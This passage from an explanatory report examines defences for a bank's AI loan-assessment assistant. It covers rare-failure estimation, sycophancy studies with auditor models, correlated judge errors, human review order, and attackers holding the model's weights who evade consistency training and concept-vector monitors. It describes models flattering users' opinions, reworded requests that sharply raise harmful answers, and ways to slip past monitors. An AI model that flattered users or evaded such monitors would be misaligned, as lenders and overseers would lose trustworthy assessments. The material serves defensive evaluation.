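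For example, suppose the steered model fails in 50 of 500 answers, and each failure is 1,000 times less likely in the original model. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the bank had sampled 500 answers from the original model, it would have had about a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to match its results. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination in two small models, and helped more with sycophancy because it was rarer. But the method requires the model's weights, which the bank won't have if it uses a closed model. It also requires a judge that can recognise each failure, and a subtly generous loan assessment is difficult to recognise.

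The wording of a question can greatly change the risk. The researchers had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the probability that Llama 3.1 8B would answer harmfully rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A low failure rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that another is safe. If 1% of the ways an analyst might phrase a question carry a high risk, the chance of using at least one risky phrasing in 100 differently phrased questions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. An attacker who chooses the input deliberately could do much better than chance, so an estimate based on ordinary inputs is not an upper limit on the risk.

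### Asking a second model

The bank could have another model check the assistant's work. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Models*, with Qwen2.5 72B as the first judge. An auditor model from a different company then read Qwen's reasoning and answer and gave the final verdict. The questions contained misleading claims about what most people, experts or the user thought. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

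| Judge | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 83.0% | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen, then GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen, then GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 89.0% |
| Qwen, then Kimi K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 71.5% |
| GLM-5 alone | 72.5% | 59.0% | 88.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 87.5% | 82.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-4o was a good auditor for claims about experts but did not help against sycophancy, where GLM-5 did best. Kimi resisted all three kinds of claim when it worked alone, but it was a very bad auditor. It must have replaced Qwen's right answer with a wrong one in at least 43% of cases with majority opinions. A model's own resistance is therefore a poor guide to how well it will correct another model.

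Wang and colleagues then chose the auditor according to the kind of misleading claim. This raised average accuracy from 80.5% for Qwen alone to 88.4%, but auditing roughly doubled the response time. They also assumed that the kind of claim was known in advance, and a bank would not know it. Kimi alone averaged 88.6% over the full set of questions, so a bank that could change its judge could have done about as well without an auditor.

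Checking one model's verdicts against another's helps less when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each model gets 10% of yes/no verdicts wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1% of cases and both are right in 81%, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, that figure rises to 5.6%. If it repeats nine out of ten, the figure is 9.2%, barely below the 10% error rate of a single model.

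Models from the same family are likely to share errors because they have similar training, but using another company's model doesn't guarantee different errors. By Wang and colleagues' measure, Qwen and GPT models behaved about as similarly as models within one family. An attack can also make models agree, as the altered picture of a cheap watch did with six commercial models. Even two models that haven't been tampered with could reach the same wrong conclusion from the same one-sided annual report.

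### Checking sources and reviewing independently

The bank can require the assistant to cite a page for every claim and have someone check those pages. This would catch an invented figure but not the omission of the note about the broken loan terms, because an omission leaves no claim to check. The reviewer also needs to start with a list of facts that matter for any loan, such as broken terms, overdue debts and the auditor's reservations, and check whether the assessment deals with each one. Putting evidence before conclusions may also help, since the AI judges that Tapwal and colleagues tested were much less influenced by labels when they had to record their evidence first.

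The order of human review matters for a similar reason. An analyst who writes down a provisional verdict before opening the assistant's page can compare the two. The trial with doctors in Pakistan had no group that worked this way, so it can't show how much this would help.

People can still be swayed after forming a view of their own. Participants in Fisher and colleagues' budget experiment started with their own views and still moved towards the chatbot's side. But if the analyst forms her view first, the bank can see the shift. It could require her to justify any change of verdict with a passage from the report, and look for firms whose assessments often improve after the assistant has given its view. The analyst should also keep her provisional verdict out of the prompt, because a sycophantic model would agree with it.

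This takes up much of the time the assistant was meant to save, so the bank could review every large loan this way and a random sample of the rest. With a 10% sample, a firm that submits one slanted report has a 90% chance of avoiding review, but one that submits 20 has only a 12% chance of avoiding it every time.

### An attacker with the same weights

An attacker with a copy of the bank's model can practise attacks on any defence that depends on the model alone. This includes consistency training, because its effects are stored in the weights. Gupta and colleagues found that the training leaves in place the few attention heads that carry a hint to the answer. Resetting those heads corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads, so the attacker would know which part of the model to target. But both Irpan and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues tested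 sycophancy with fixed sets of hints, so it is unknown how well the training works against an attacker who searches for new ones.

Concept vectors have a similar weakness. Scherbakov and colleagues chose which concepts to steer against after seeing what the jailbreaks activated, so the jailbreaks were not designed to evade that defence. An attacker with the weights could discard any document that triggers the monitor. Keeping the bank's vectors secret would hardly help, because the attacker could build their own. Vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues built from two separate halves of their stories had a cosine similarity of over 0.99. It may still be impossible for a document to slant the answer while keeping every reading normal, but this needs testing against an attacker who is trying to do both.

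Paired tests are harder to defeat with a copy of the model. If one paragraph causes the verdict, removing it will change the verdict, however the attacker found the paragraph. But an attacker who spreads the slant over many sections could use the copy to check that no single removal changes the verdict. A second model whose weights the attacker lacks also helps, unless the attack transfers to it, as the altered pictures did to commercial models.

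Defences that bring in information from outside the model and the report depend least on the weights. The Provenance Gate can't do this here because the firm wrote the record. The bank could instead ask the firm's existing lenders whether it kept to its loan terms, and the annual report wouldn't change their answer.
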